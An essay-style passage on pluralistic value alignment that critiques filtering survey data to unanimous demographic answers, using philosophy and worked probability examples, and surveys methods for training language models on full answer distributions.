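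Even so, some subgroups benefited much less than others. Before training, accuracy for Malays aged 55 to 64 was the second lowest of the 13 subgroups in that set. This subgroup gained the least from training and finished with the lowest accuracy, 55.2%, and the largest errors.

Tan and colleagues warn that modal targets may silence minority viewpoints within subgroups, but none of their scores could detect this. If 40% of a subgroup rejects the modal answer, a model with perfect accuracy always gives the answer those people reject.

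The study doesn't test consensus filtering, because it never removes a subgroup's answer for lack of agreement among its members. Its subgroups are also so much broader than DVMap's cells that a unanimity rule would have removed nearly all of them on most questions. A direct test would train the same models on equal amounts of data, once with all modal answers and once with only those that won by a wide margin, and compare the results for each subgroup.

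## Judge whether a group's agreement carries moral authority

Suppose that a cell passes every check so far. It contains thirty married Catholic women, all thirty agree that men make better political leaders, and all thirty give the same answer when interviewed again two weeks later. Even with agreement this strong, a developer who wants an assistant to act on it, and not just predict their answers, still needs a reason why it should count. The best candidates are that people who agree are probably right, that their agreement makes a rule legitimate, and that outsiders ought to respect a community's own values.

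### Whether people who agree are probably right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what philosophers now call the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number $n$ of people vote on it. Each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

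If $p$ is 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 people it is right 98% of the time. With enough voters, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. But if $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With $p = 0.4$, the majority in a group of 101 people is right only 2% of the time.

To apply this to a demographic cell, we need to know how much a particular split of answers tells us. If the two answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the larger side leads by $m$ people, it is right with probability

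$$\frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}.$$

Only the lead matters. Ten people who divide 7 to 3 are as good as four who all agree. With $p = 0.6$, this gives:

| Answers in the cell | Chance that the larger side is right | DVMap's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | Keep |
| Two who agree | 69% | Keep |
| Ten who agree | 98% | Keep |
| Seven against three | 84% | Discard |
| Sixty against forty | over 99.9% | Discard |

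Even if Condorcet's conditions hold, they favour majority voting in large groups, not a unanimity rule. Under those conditions, single respondents, who make up most of DVMap's corpus, are the least reliable.

The conditions often fail anyway. Some survey questions, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life, have no correct answer. The question about political leaders is closer to what Condorcet had in mind, since it is partly about how well men and women govern. But the group's members must still be right more often than not, and on such questions they may share a prejudice. In 1959, two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a national referendum refused to give women the vote, and asking more men would not have helped.

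Independence is an even bigger problem, because people with the same profile have often had similar schooling, sermons and news. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that the causes which make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing. To see how much this matters, suppose that on a share $c$ of questions everyone in a cell takes the answer from one common source, which is right with probability $p$, and that on the rest they judge independently. If all $n$ members agree, they are right with probability

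$$\frac{c\,p + (1-c)\,p^n}{c + (1-c)\left(p^n + (1-p)^n\right)}.$$

When ten people who are each right 60% of the time all agree, their answer has a 98% chance of being right if they never share a source. If they share one on only a tenth of questions, the chance falls to 62%, barely better than asking one person. Ten independent people would all agree on fewer than 1% of questions, so when all ten do agree, a common source is a much more likely explanation than independent judgment.

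In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) also argue, without the arithmetic, that agreement confirms a conclusion more strongly, other things equal, when people reach it by different reasoning or from different evidence. They also review research on conformity, which finds that people in socially uniform groups sometimes hide their doubts in order to belong, even when the consensus is an illusion. That research is about people who deal with each other, and survey respondents are mostly strangers. But respondents may have learned from their own neighbours and relatives which answers to avoid.

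If agreement counts as evidence, it is most persuasive when it comes from people with different backgrounds, but consensus filtering selects for agreement within a demographic group.

### Whether agreement makes a rule legitimate

People can have good reason to accept a rule that isn't the best one if it came about in the right way. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a state could be legitimate when its citizens hold different religious and moral outlooks, as he thought reasonable people always will in a free society. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens endorse the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because she believes faith is worthless if the state compels it, and an atheist might support it because he believes people should run their own lives.

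A unanimous demographic cell is close to the opposite of this. DVMap's profile includes religion, so everyone in a cell has the same religion or none, and their agreement doesn't show that people of another faith could accept the answer. Rawls also limited the idea to the basic structure of a state, such as voting rights and freedom of conscience. He did not expect citizens to agree about how important leisure is or whether to make one's parents proud. He held that a whole society could keep sharing one moral or religious outlook only if the state used its power oppressively. That claim is about societies, not groups of ten, but it is a reason to be suspicious when every cell in a country gives the same answer to a contested moral question.

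Survey data could still help a developer who wants to follow Rawls. The developer would look for answers that are popular across cells with different religions, incomes and countries, which would be a better sign of overlap than unanimity within one cell. This would not be enough, because a survey records what people choose, not whether they have reasons to accept it as a shared rule.

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for agreement across cultures. They trained a separate language model on each of eight countries' World Values Survey answers, preserving the share of respondents who gave each answer, and had pairs of models negotiate over disputed topics. Each model earned points for staying close to its original position, for making proposals close to the other's position, and for not repeating itself.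 The negotiation stopped when neither model could raise its score by changing its proposals. Acceptance, estimated from how predictable each model's statements were to the other, averaged 84%, compared with 41% after an ordinary debate.

The paper cites Rawls for the idea that each side keeps its core principles and compromises on the rest. Rawls was wary of this. He did not want principles of justice designed as a compromise between existing outlooks, and he distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. More importantly, no Iraqi or American agreed to anything in the experiment. The method may be a good way to find proposals to put to people, but a proposal becomes legitimate, if at all, when the people themselves accept it.

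### Whether a community's own values deserve deference

A simpler argument relies on neither truth nor political legitimacy. Many language models lean towards the values of rich Western countries, a complaint Zhu and colleagues begin with. If the members of a community agree about how to live, it seems arrogant for a company in California to build a different view into the assistant they use. This is the most attractive of the three arguments, and it is a serious objection to a developer who would otherwise impose one outlook on everybody.

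The moral authority of a group's agreement depends on the group being a community. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished a social group, whose members identify with each other and share a way of life or a history, from an aggregate, which is any set of people who share an attribute. Brazilian Catholics may be a social group, but Brazilian Catholics who are also middle-income married women aged 36 to 50, with children and full-time jobs at private employers, are an aggregate. These women have no meetings, no newspaper and no way of deciding anything together, so their matching answers are not a decision that anyone could defer to.

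Even when a group is a real community, it matters whether the claim to respect belongs to the group or to each member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* points out that an individual can hold a right because they belong to a group, as when a member of a university has a right to use its library. If each Catholic can claim respect for Catholic values, so can a woman who disagrees with her fellow Catholics. The philosopher Will Kymlicka made a related distinction in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He defended rules that protect a minority culture from the larger society's decisions, but was far more doubtful about rules that protect it from its own dissenting members. A model that avoids imposing Western values on Egyptian Muslims offers the first kind of protection, while telling every Egyptian Muslim woman what women like her believe comes closer to the second.

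### Speaking for a group without assuming an essence

If a demographic profile determines one answer, that suggests everyone who fits the profile is alike in the way that matters. Philosophers call this essentialism, the belief that members of a group share some nature that makes them what they are. Essentialism is a familiar problem in debates about political representation, because the case for more women in parliament seems to need the premise that women have something in common to represent.

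The political scientist Jane Mansbridge took up that problem in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She argued that they should, but only in certain circumstances, such as when past mistreatment has left people unwilling to confide in a representative from outside the group, or when parties have not yet taken positions on an issue that affects the group. These reasons depend on the group's history and don't assume that its members share an essential nature. She also argued that a legislature needs several representatives from a disadvantaged group, because one representative could not bring the group's range of views into deliberations, even if she held the majority's opinion.

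In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young distinguished a group's perspective from its opinions. People in a similar social position tend to notice the same things and start from the same questions, but they can reach different conclusions. Her example was the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose columnists ranged from libertarians to socialists, but whose choice of stories showed a recognisable perspective. If Young is right, consensus filtering mistakenly selects for shared opinions rather than a shared perspective. Two women with the same profile can disagree and still share a perspective, and a multiple-choice answer captures almost nothing of it.

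Fazelpour and Fleisher apply a similar distinction to how developers recruit people. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that people in marginalised positions can come to understand some things better than others do, such as which remarks work as insults. They develop this understanding by reflecting together and resisting mistreatment, not just by belonging to the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn that if minority annotators have had no chance to develop it, adding more of them may not improve a dataset on hate speech and may give the developer false confidence. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations. The same caution applies to a cell of survey respondents, because their agreement isn't expertise and the one member who has thought hard about an issue may be the one who disagrees.

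Demographic labels are still useful. Wu and Bodhwani consider them most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, rather than as a sign that the population has one canonical view. They also accept that a target concentrated on one answer can be appropriate where people strongly agree.

### Minorities within the group

The legal philosopher Leslie Green named minorities within minority groups "internal minorities". In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), Green argued that they need protection too, since they are vulnerable both to the wider society and to their own community. They need it even if they can leave, because leaving may mean losing their family, language and work.

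A survey interviewer might ask a lesbian in a conservative religious town whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. DVMap's profile does not record sexual orientation, so it puts her in the same cell as heterosexual women of her age, faith and schooling. If the other women all agree and she disagrees, the filter discards the cell's answer. If the survey never reaches her, their answer is unanimous, and the corpus records it as the view of people like her. She could leave her church, with difficulty, but she cannot leave a profile that a model fills in from her age, country and religion.

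Susan Moller Okin made a related argument in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). The customs a community most wants to protect often concern marriage, children and the home, where men have had power over women, so deferring to the community can mean deferring to its men. She added that younger women have to take part too, because older women have often come to support the existing arrangement and have some standing in it.

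Consensus filtering does better than a national label, which would let Egyptian men's answers stand for Egyptian women's. DVMap separates women from men and younger women from older women, so differences between their answers remain in the data. These narrow cells help protect a minority only if the survey records the characteristic that defines it.

### Agreement that people have learned to live with

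People sometimes want less because they have been able to get less. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). If a whole group has faced the same limits, its members may agree because they have adapted in the same way.

The economist Amartya Sen has often cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were one of the most deprived groups in Bengal. Sen concluded that people who have been deprived for a long time may stop seeing their condition as something to complain about. Two widows drawn at random would have given matching answers 95% of the time, and two widowers about half the time. A consensus filter would therefore have kept nearly all of the widows' answers, which probably hid illness,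 and discarded about half of the widowers' answers.

Answers to several of DVMap's 16 questions are prone to this kind of adaptation, including those on happiness, life satisfaction, household finances and men as leaders. A model could correctly predict that poor widows will say they are content, but an assistant that offered them less help for that reason would be making a mistake that Sen described decades ago.

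The idea is easy to abuse, however, since any answer an outsider dislikes can look like the product of oppression. Uma Narayan discussed this in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), using the example of women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live largely in seclusion. They resented some of the restrictions but valued the standing that came with them, and they knew well what they were giving up. Narayan objected to treating such women as either dupes or prisoners. So a developer can't throw out a group's answer merely because it favours an unequal arrangement. Still, adaptive preferences show that unanimity doesn't settle whether the arrangement is good for the people who accept it. To find that out, the developer would have to ask what they would choose if they had other options.

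### What a dissenting answer is worth

Mill gave the classic case for hearing dissenters. He wrote that if everyone but one person held the same opinion, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. He argued that the dissenter may be right or, if mostly wrong, may still hold some part of the truth that the majority has missed. Even if the majority is entirely right, he added, people who never have to defend a belief soon forget the grounds for it and hold it as a prejudice.

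Mill's reasons for protecting dissent also apply to deleting a row from a training corpus, because they concern what listeners lose. The deletion doesn't stop anyone from speaking, as the laws and social pressure he wrote about do, but someone who uses the trained model will not learn that one in three people with this profile thinks otherwise. Mill would still have found little of value in the row itself, because he wanted people to hear the dissenter's arguments. A survey records only "disagree", so even a developer who keeps every answer doesn't keep those arguments.

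Fazelpour and Fleisher update this argument for AI development. They use "perspectival homogenization" for any step that unjustifiably excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its effect. It can happen when developers choose whom to ask, take a majority vote, or decide what to report. Fazelpour and Fleisher think developers should look for it at every step, because the team that builds a dataset usually can't control the models others train on it.

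They also argue, contrary to a common view, that disagreement matters even when there is a right answer. In their example, a tester notices that an AI system's output would let an attacker identify someone by combining it with another dataset. The other testers don't know about that dataset and see no problem. If each works alone and the majority decides, the one correct judgement looks like an outlier. Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a conclusion. If annotators were divided over a type of post, people should have less confidence in a classifier trained on their labels, but they can't make that adjustment if they see only the final labels.

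But Fazelpour and Fleisher say that disagreement has to be relevant to the task, and that not every minority position deserves to survive. They recommend that developers ask people for their reasons, so that unsupported judgements count for less. This is practical for annotation, but too late for an existing survey, because nobody asked the respondents why they answered as they did.

### Replies in defence of the filter

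Consensus filtering can be defended as making no moral claim. Zhu and colleagues say that their profiles capture typical social roles and not individuals, and a model of social roles only has to be accurate. This is a good defence if the model predicts survey answers. It is weaker for the advisory systems, personalised assistants and role-playing agents that their paper opens with, and they describe the method as value alignment throughout. An adviser that has learned what people like you believe is likely to base its advice on those beliefs. Whoever deploys it that way takes on the claim that a group's agreement carries moral authority, even if the researchers who built the corpus never made that claim.

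Another reply is that every alignment target involves selection. Somebody chose the 16 questions, the ten countries and the respondents, and no dataset contains every opinion. This is true, so leaving people out is not by itself an objection to the method. But choosing a question because it concerns values does not depend on how anybody answers it. A consensus rule keeps or drops a person's answer according to whether others in the group agree, so it removes unpopular views more often. A developer may have a good reason for such a rule, such as removing errors, but has to show that the reason applies.

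Defenders can also point out that groups do have shared interests, which is consistent with the objections to essentialism. Most tenants want lower rents, and members of a persecuted faith all have an interest in being left alone. But an interest is different from an opinion, and agreement on a survey is a poor test of whether a group shares an interest. The widows near Calcutta shared an interest in medical care, but hardly any of them expressed it. In one of Mansbridge's examples, Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, persuaded the Senate to reverse itself and refuse to renew a patent on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. Most senators had not seen the matter as important, and it had probably never appeared in a survey. Finding a group's interests takes some knowledge of its circumstances, and its members may well disagree about how to pursue them.

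The strongest reply is that if a group's unanimous agreement has no moral authority, the full distribution of its answers has none either. If 80% of a group holds a prejudice, recording that accurately doesn't justify the prejudice. Weighting each view by its number of supporters lets the larger side win, and Mill's lone dissenter would get a share too small to notice.

This is correct, and anyone who prefers distributions should concede it. A distribution contains more information than a filtered answer, including the fact that people disagree. What to do about the disagreement is a separate decision. Fazelpour and Fleisher, for example, endorse giving competing views equal space when they are equally well justified, and space in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. Both rules depend on how well justified the views are, which counting answers cannot establish.

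### Seeking agreement among people who differ

Developers sometimes still need a single answer. An assistant can't follow two contradictory rules about medical advice, just as a council has to set one speed limit. One way to get an answer with some claim to legitimacy is to ask people who disagree what they could all accept. This also produces agreement, but it does so by giving dissenters an option they can accept rather than by excluding them.

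Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tried this at DeepMind with small groups of people in Britain. Each participant wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each candidate, and a formula combined the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into a score for the group:

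$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the least satisfied people count. Suppose four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and would all rate another 5. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the plain average, and the first statement wins by 5.75 to 5. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest rating matters, and the second wins by 5 to 2. Setting $\alpha$ therefore makes the choice between pleasing the majority and protecting the dissenter explicit, so people can debate it. In the experiments, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to the ratings, perhaps because the statements with the highest average already took account of the minority.

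About half of the rounds began with group members on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of those, at least one statement from the main model won at least mild agreement from everyone. Bakker and colleagues also tested withholding some participants' opinions from the model. Those participants rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than the others did on the seven-point scale, but judged the writing to be about as good. The study could measure this difference because the excluded participants rated the statements, whereas people whose answers a consensus filter removes don't get to rate the result.

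The statements could still leave out a dissenter's position. In one example, two participants were mostly content with current speed limits, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement described the limits as appropriate and included calls for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speed. It mentioned the third participant's concern about pollution but omitted the demand for lower limits. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could misrepresent the minority by presenting such a statement as unanimous.

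The successor to this system lets dissenters respond before the group's statement is final. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people. It ranks candidate statements by simulating an election among the participants. The participants then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses these to revise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

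In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. A text analysis found that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised one, so objecting increased their influence on the text. Even so, the majority side grew in more rounds (29% to 32%) than the minority side did (20% to 26%). In one set of groups, the share of groups entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so most remained divided. In a third of rounds, participants said afterwards that their original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's statement did.

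Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. In what they call "settled disagreement", people endorse the statement as a fair account of where they differ. That is an honourable outcome, and a unanimity filter can't produce it. But *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high ratings don't reveal whether people reasoned their way to common ground or merely accepted wording bland enough for everyone. The experiments offer some evidence that people did more than accept the wording, since their own positions converged, but not when they only read each other's opinions. The experiments still can't show that better arguments caused the change. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to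 work things out together.

How much protection a minority gets depends on details that developers can change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, notes that the voting rule could give minorities extra weight. It also notes that the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Their simulated votes would then be wrong even if the voting rule were fair. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a voting rule that guarantees minority groups some influence on the result and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. This is closer to what Rawls had in mind than simple majority rule, because it aims for statements that each side can accept.

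Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used agreement to write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. To produce a public version, 1,002 Americans voted on statements about how an AI should behave and proposed their own. After moderators had removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, without using demographics, and gave each statement $s$ a score for agreement across the groups:

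$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Because the score multiplies the share of each group that agreed, a large group can't outvote a small one. One group was almost twice the size of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one had agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would have supported it, but its score would have been only 0.57, below the effective cutoff of 0.723. If 86% of each group had agreed, the score would have been 0.74 and the statement would have passed. The cutoff had no moral basis. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two trained models would be comparable.

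*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is fair, although a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each opinion group agreed with it, which is well above a bare majority. Up to 27.7% of a group could still reject a principle that then governed the model, and those people got no further say. Like consensus filtering, the method excluded principles on which the two groups clashed, and the constitution does not record the clash. But these participants knew they were voting on rules for an AI, could propose alternatives, and could block a statement if enough of their group opposed it. The researchers also published the votes, so anyone can look up what the losing side wanted.

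Fazelpour and Fleisher think that methods of this kind avoid the tyranny of the majority but still give up too much, because they dissolve disagreement by searching for judgements that everyone shares and rarely let participants argue with each other. In the Habermas Machine each person deals only with the system, and in the constitution experiment people voted on one another's statements without discussing them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) likewise read Rawls's later work, along with that of Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, as requiring that real conflicts of value stay visible. A developer could meet much of this criticism with little effort by publishing, next to each agreed statement, how many people rejected it and why.

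## Train on the full distribution of answers

Even if the training data includes every answer, a model may not learn how a group's answers are divided. That also depends on the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to increase. DVMap's reward would push a model toward a single answer even if Zhu and colleagues had filtered nothing out. A different objective would train the same model to report the split.

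### How the objective determines what a model learns

Suppose that 60% of a group give the first of three answers, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model gives these answers with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Under a 0/1 reward like DVMap's, it earns 1 if its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is

$$0.6\,q_1 + 0.3\,q_2 + 0.1\,q_3 \;\le\; 0.6\,(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) = 0.6.$$

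The model reaches 0.6 only by giving the first answer every time. If it divided its answers 60/30/10, as the group does, it would score $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. Training therefore moves the model away from the group's actual distribution of answers.

A logarithmic score gives the model $\ln q_k$ when the member's answer is $k$, so the score depends on how much probability the model had placed on that answer. With $p_k$ for the group's true shares, the average score is $\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$. To find its maximum, compare it with the score for reporting the true shares, using the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$:

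$$\sum_k p_k \ln q_k - \sum_k p_k \ln p_k = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Reporting the group's true shares gives the best possible score, which is the negative of the group's entropy, here −0.90. Any other report scores lower.

| Probabilities the model gives | Average 0/1 reward | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.60 | minus infinity |
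| 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.56 | −1.26 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.46 | −0.90 |
| Equal thirds | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Partial credit for near misses, which Zhu and colleagues also tried, would not solve the problem. If a reward judges one answer at a time, its expected value is a weighted sum of the model's answer probabilities $q_k$, and putting all the probability on the answer with the highest weight maximises that sum. Partial credit can only change which answer has the highest weight. If credit falls in proportion to the distance from the recorded answer, that answer is the group's median instead of its most common one.

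When a group is unanimous, its true shares are 100/0/0, and a model gets the best log score by reporting that single answer. A developer who trains on distributions can therefore still represent consensus wherever it exists.

The developer doesn't need to calculate shares before using the log score. If ten people with the same profile answer a question and the model is scored $\ln q_k$ on each person's answer, the average over the ten is the same $\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$. Developers ordinarily train language models on text this way, by raising the log probability of whatever comes next. If two women with identical profiles give opposite answers, training on both teaches the model to give each answer about half the probability.

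### Fine-tuning on answer shares

To build a model that predicts how groups of Americans answer surveys, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained on the shares themselves. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers. The training questions come from Pew Research Center surveys, and the 22 training groups each share one trait, such as living in the South or identifying as a Republican. The prompt names a group and lists the options as letters. The model's probabilities for the letters are its predicted distribution, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that prediction and the real one:

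$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} = \sum_k p_k \ln p_k - \sum_k p_k \ln q_k.$$

The first sum does not depend on the model, so reducing the divergence is the same as raising the log score.

Suh and colleagues tested four models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys, measuring the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers. Assigning equal probability to every option gave a distance of 0.178. Random resamples of the respondents differed from the full group by 0.031, which is about as close as any prediction could come. The models' distances were 0.138 to 0.173 with the best prompts and 0.094 to 0.106 after fine-tuning. The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 46%, but the distances it gives for this test imply 32% to 40%.

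They also varied the training target while keeping the model (Llama-2-7B) and the questions the same. This is the most direct test of what a developer gives up by training on modal answers:

| Training target | Distance on Pew questions | Distance on General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 single answers in proportion to the shares | 0.110 | 0.130 |
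| 100 single answers in proportion to the shares | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The shares themselves | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |

On the Pew questions, training on the most common answer did barely better than giving every option equal probability. Training on single answers in the right proportions did almost as well as training on the full set of shares, as expected from the algebra. The test is hard on the first method in one respect, because a model that always names the most common answer correctly still scores badly when the group is divided. But a developer who needs to know how a group divides can't learn that from a model trained only on the most common answer.

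A method can get better at naming a group's most common answer and still predict the full distribution poorly. Modular Pluralism, a method from 2024, combines several language models that its developers trained on texts from different communities. In tests by Suh and colleagues, it cut the error rate in naming the most common answer from 72.7% with simple prompting to 55.6%. But its distance from the real distribution was 0.285, far worse than that of a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

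Fine-tuning on shares also improved predictions for groups that were missing from the training data. It closed 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting and the resampling limit for the 22 training groups, and 43% on average for the others. Among those other groups, the improvement was smallest for Americans whose race the survey records as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%). After fine-tuning, predictions for one level of education also resembled the answers of neighbouring levels more than those of distant ones, as real answers do. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning, so it had learned something about the groups and not just about Americans in general.

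More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset produced about three quarters of the gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that it would take 25 times as much data to bring one of the models down to 0.07. They leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, which is an important gap for anyone who wants to replace DVMap's target, because its profiles combine 11 traits.

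In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same objective to the World Values Survey, with whole countries as the groups. They trained seven models on answers from 46 countries to the survey's earlier questions, then tested them on other countries and on later questions. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 1 means identical distributions. Training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but about 0.78 on new questions, where DVMap also did poorly.

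The same study also tested the fine-tuned models with the country in each prompt replaced by a random one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.786, keeping about four fifths of its improvement. Across the seven models, the share kept ranged from roughly half to nine tenths. Much of what these models learned is therefore how people anywhere tend to answer a question, and only the rest is specific to the country. Cao and colleagues also found that every model's predictions varied less from country to country than real answers do, and they advise against using such models in place of surveys for now.

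Training on distributions did not make the models worse at identifying the most common answer. In a sample of ten countries, on a Pew survey not used in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's top answer matched the country's most common one 47% of the time before training and 56% afterwards. In a set of middle-income countries, the match rate rose from 45% to 57%. Developers who want a single answer can still take the most likely one from the predicted distribution, which they couldn't reconstruct from that answer alone.

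### Correcting the predictions of an existing model

Many developers can't retrain the model they use because its owner offers it only as a service, but they can still correct its output. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models for distributions of answers in three ways: having the model state percentages, asking it the same question five times, and asking it five paraphrases. They then fitted a regression that adjusts the model's percentages to be closer to those of real respondents, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

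Across three surveys, including the World Values Survey, the correction improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten known distributions could be enough to fit the correction. Adding demographic details to the prompt often made no difference or made the match worse. The correction helped some demographic groups and hurt others.

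These gains are less impressive than they look. On the World Values Survey, when the prompt contained no demographic information, nine of the 15 corrected results for the five main models have the same score, 80.3. Different models asked in different ways would be unlikely to score the same to the decimal if their predictions still affected the results. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to ignore the model's predictions and give every option about the same share, which is a safe guess when a model is overconfident.

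The correction is also limited because, as Kambhatla and colleagues describe the training data, the regression takes one percentage at a time. In their example, a model gives 20% to each of two answers about trust in doctors and nurses, but people's real shares are 50% and 10%. A regression given only "20%" has to change both by the same amount. It can make a model's estimates less extreme, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks about a group. Before relying on such a correction, a developer should check that it beats giving every answer an equal share.

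### Several reward functions in place of one

Survey questions have a fixed list of options, but chatbots write free text, and developers usually train them on people's comparisons of replies. An ordinary reward model turns these comparisons into one score per reply, and the chatbot learns to write the replies that score highest. If 70% of people prefer a formal reply and 30% a casual one, the chatbot will tend to write formally for everyone. This is the same 0/1 problem. The reward model's scores may well reflect the 30% who disagree, but training the chatbot to maximise a single score discards that information.

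Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. For every pair of replies, the combined weight of the functions that prefer one reply should equal the share of people who prefer it. In the example, functions with a total weight of 0.7 would favour the formal reply and the rest would favour the casual one. With $p$ for the true share, $\alpha_j$ for the weight of function $r_j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement inside is true, the average error is

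$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)] - p\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies. Squared error shares the useful property of the log score, because it too is lowest when the reported share is the true one. Each reward function can then train its own version of the chatbot, and each version has a consistent outlook.

The set can be small for the same reason that an opinion poll can. If a developer could copy the preferences of $m$ people chosen at random, the squared error in any share $p$ would average $p(1-p)/m$, which is never more than $1/(4m)$. With twenty-five people, the average is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and show that the developer can leave out extreme reward functions with a limited loss of accuracy. But finding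 a perfect set is computationally intractable, so they build one step by step. They train a reward function on the recorded shares, train the next one on the remaining error, and readjust the weights each time.

They tested this on four collections of comparisons, one of which used scores from other models instead of human judgements. Two to four reward functions were enough to beat the best possible single function that always gives one reply 100% and the other 0%. Such a function is easy to beat because, even when it correctly favours the majority's choice, its squared error on a 70/30 comparison is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. But a chatbot trained on a single reward ends up behaving much like this.

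The approach does not need demographic groups. Halpern and colleagues deliberately avoid them because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. However, the resulting reward functions may not correspond to any real people. Suppose half of all users prefer formality in emails and half prefer it in recipes. These might be the same users, or the two preferences might be unrelated, but the share of users with each preference is the same either way. A developer should therefore not describe one of the functions as a community's view.

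Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, keep a single model and change its training labels instead. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred reply as preferred with certainty. Pan and colleagues replace that with a strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and train on

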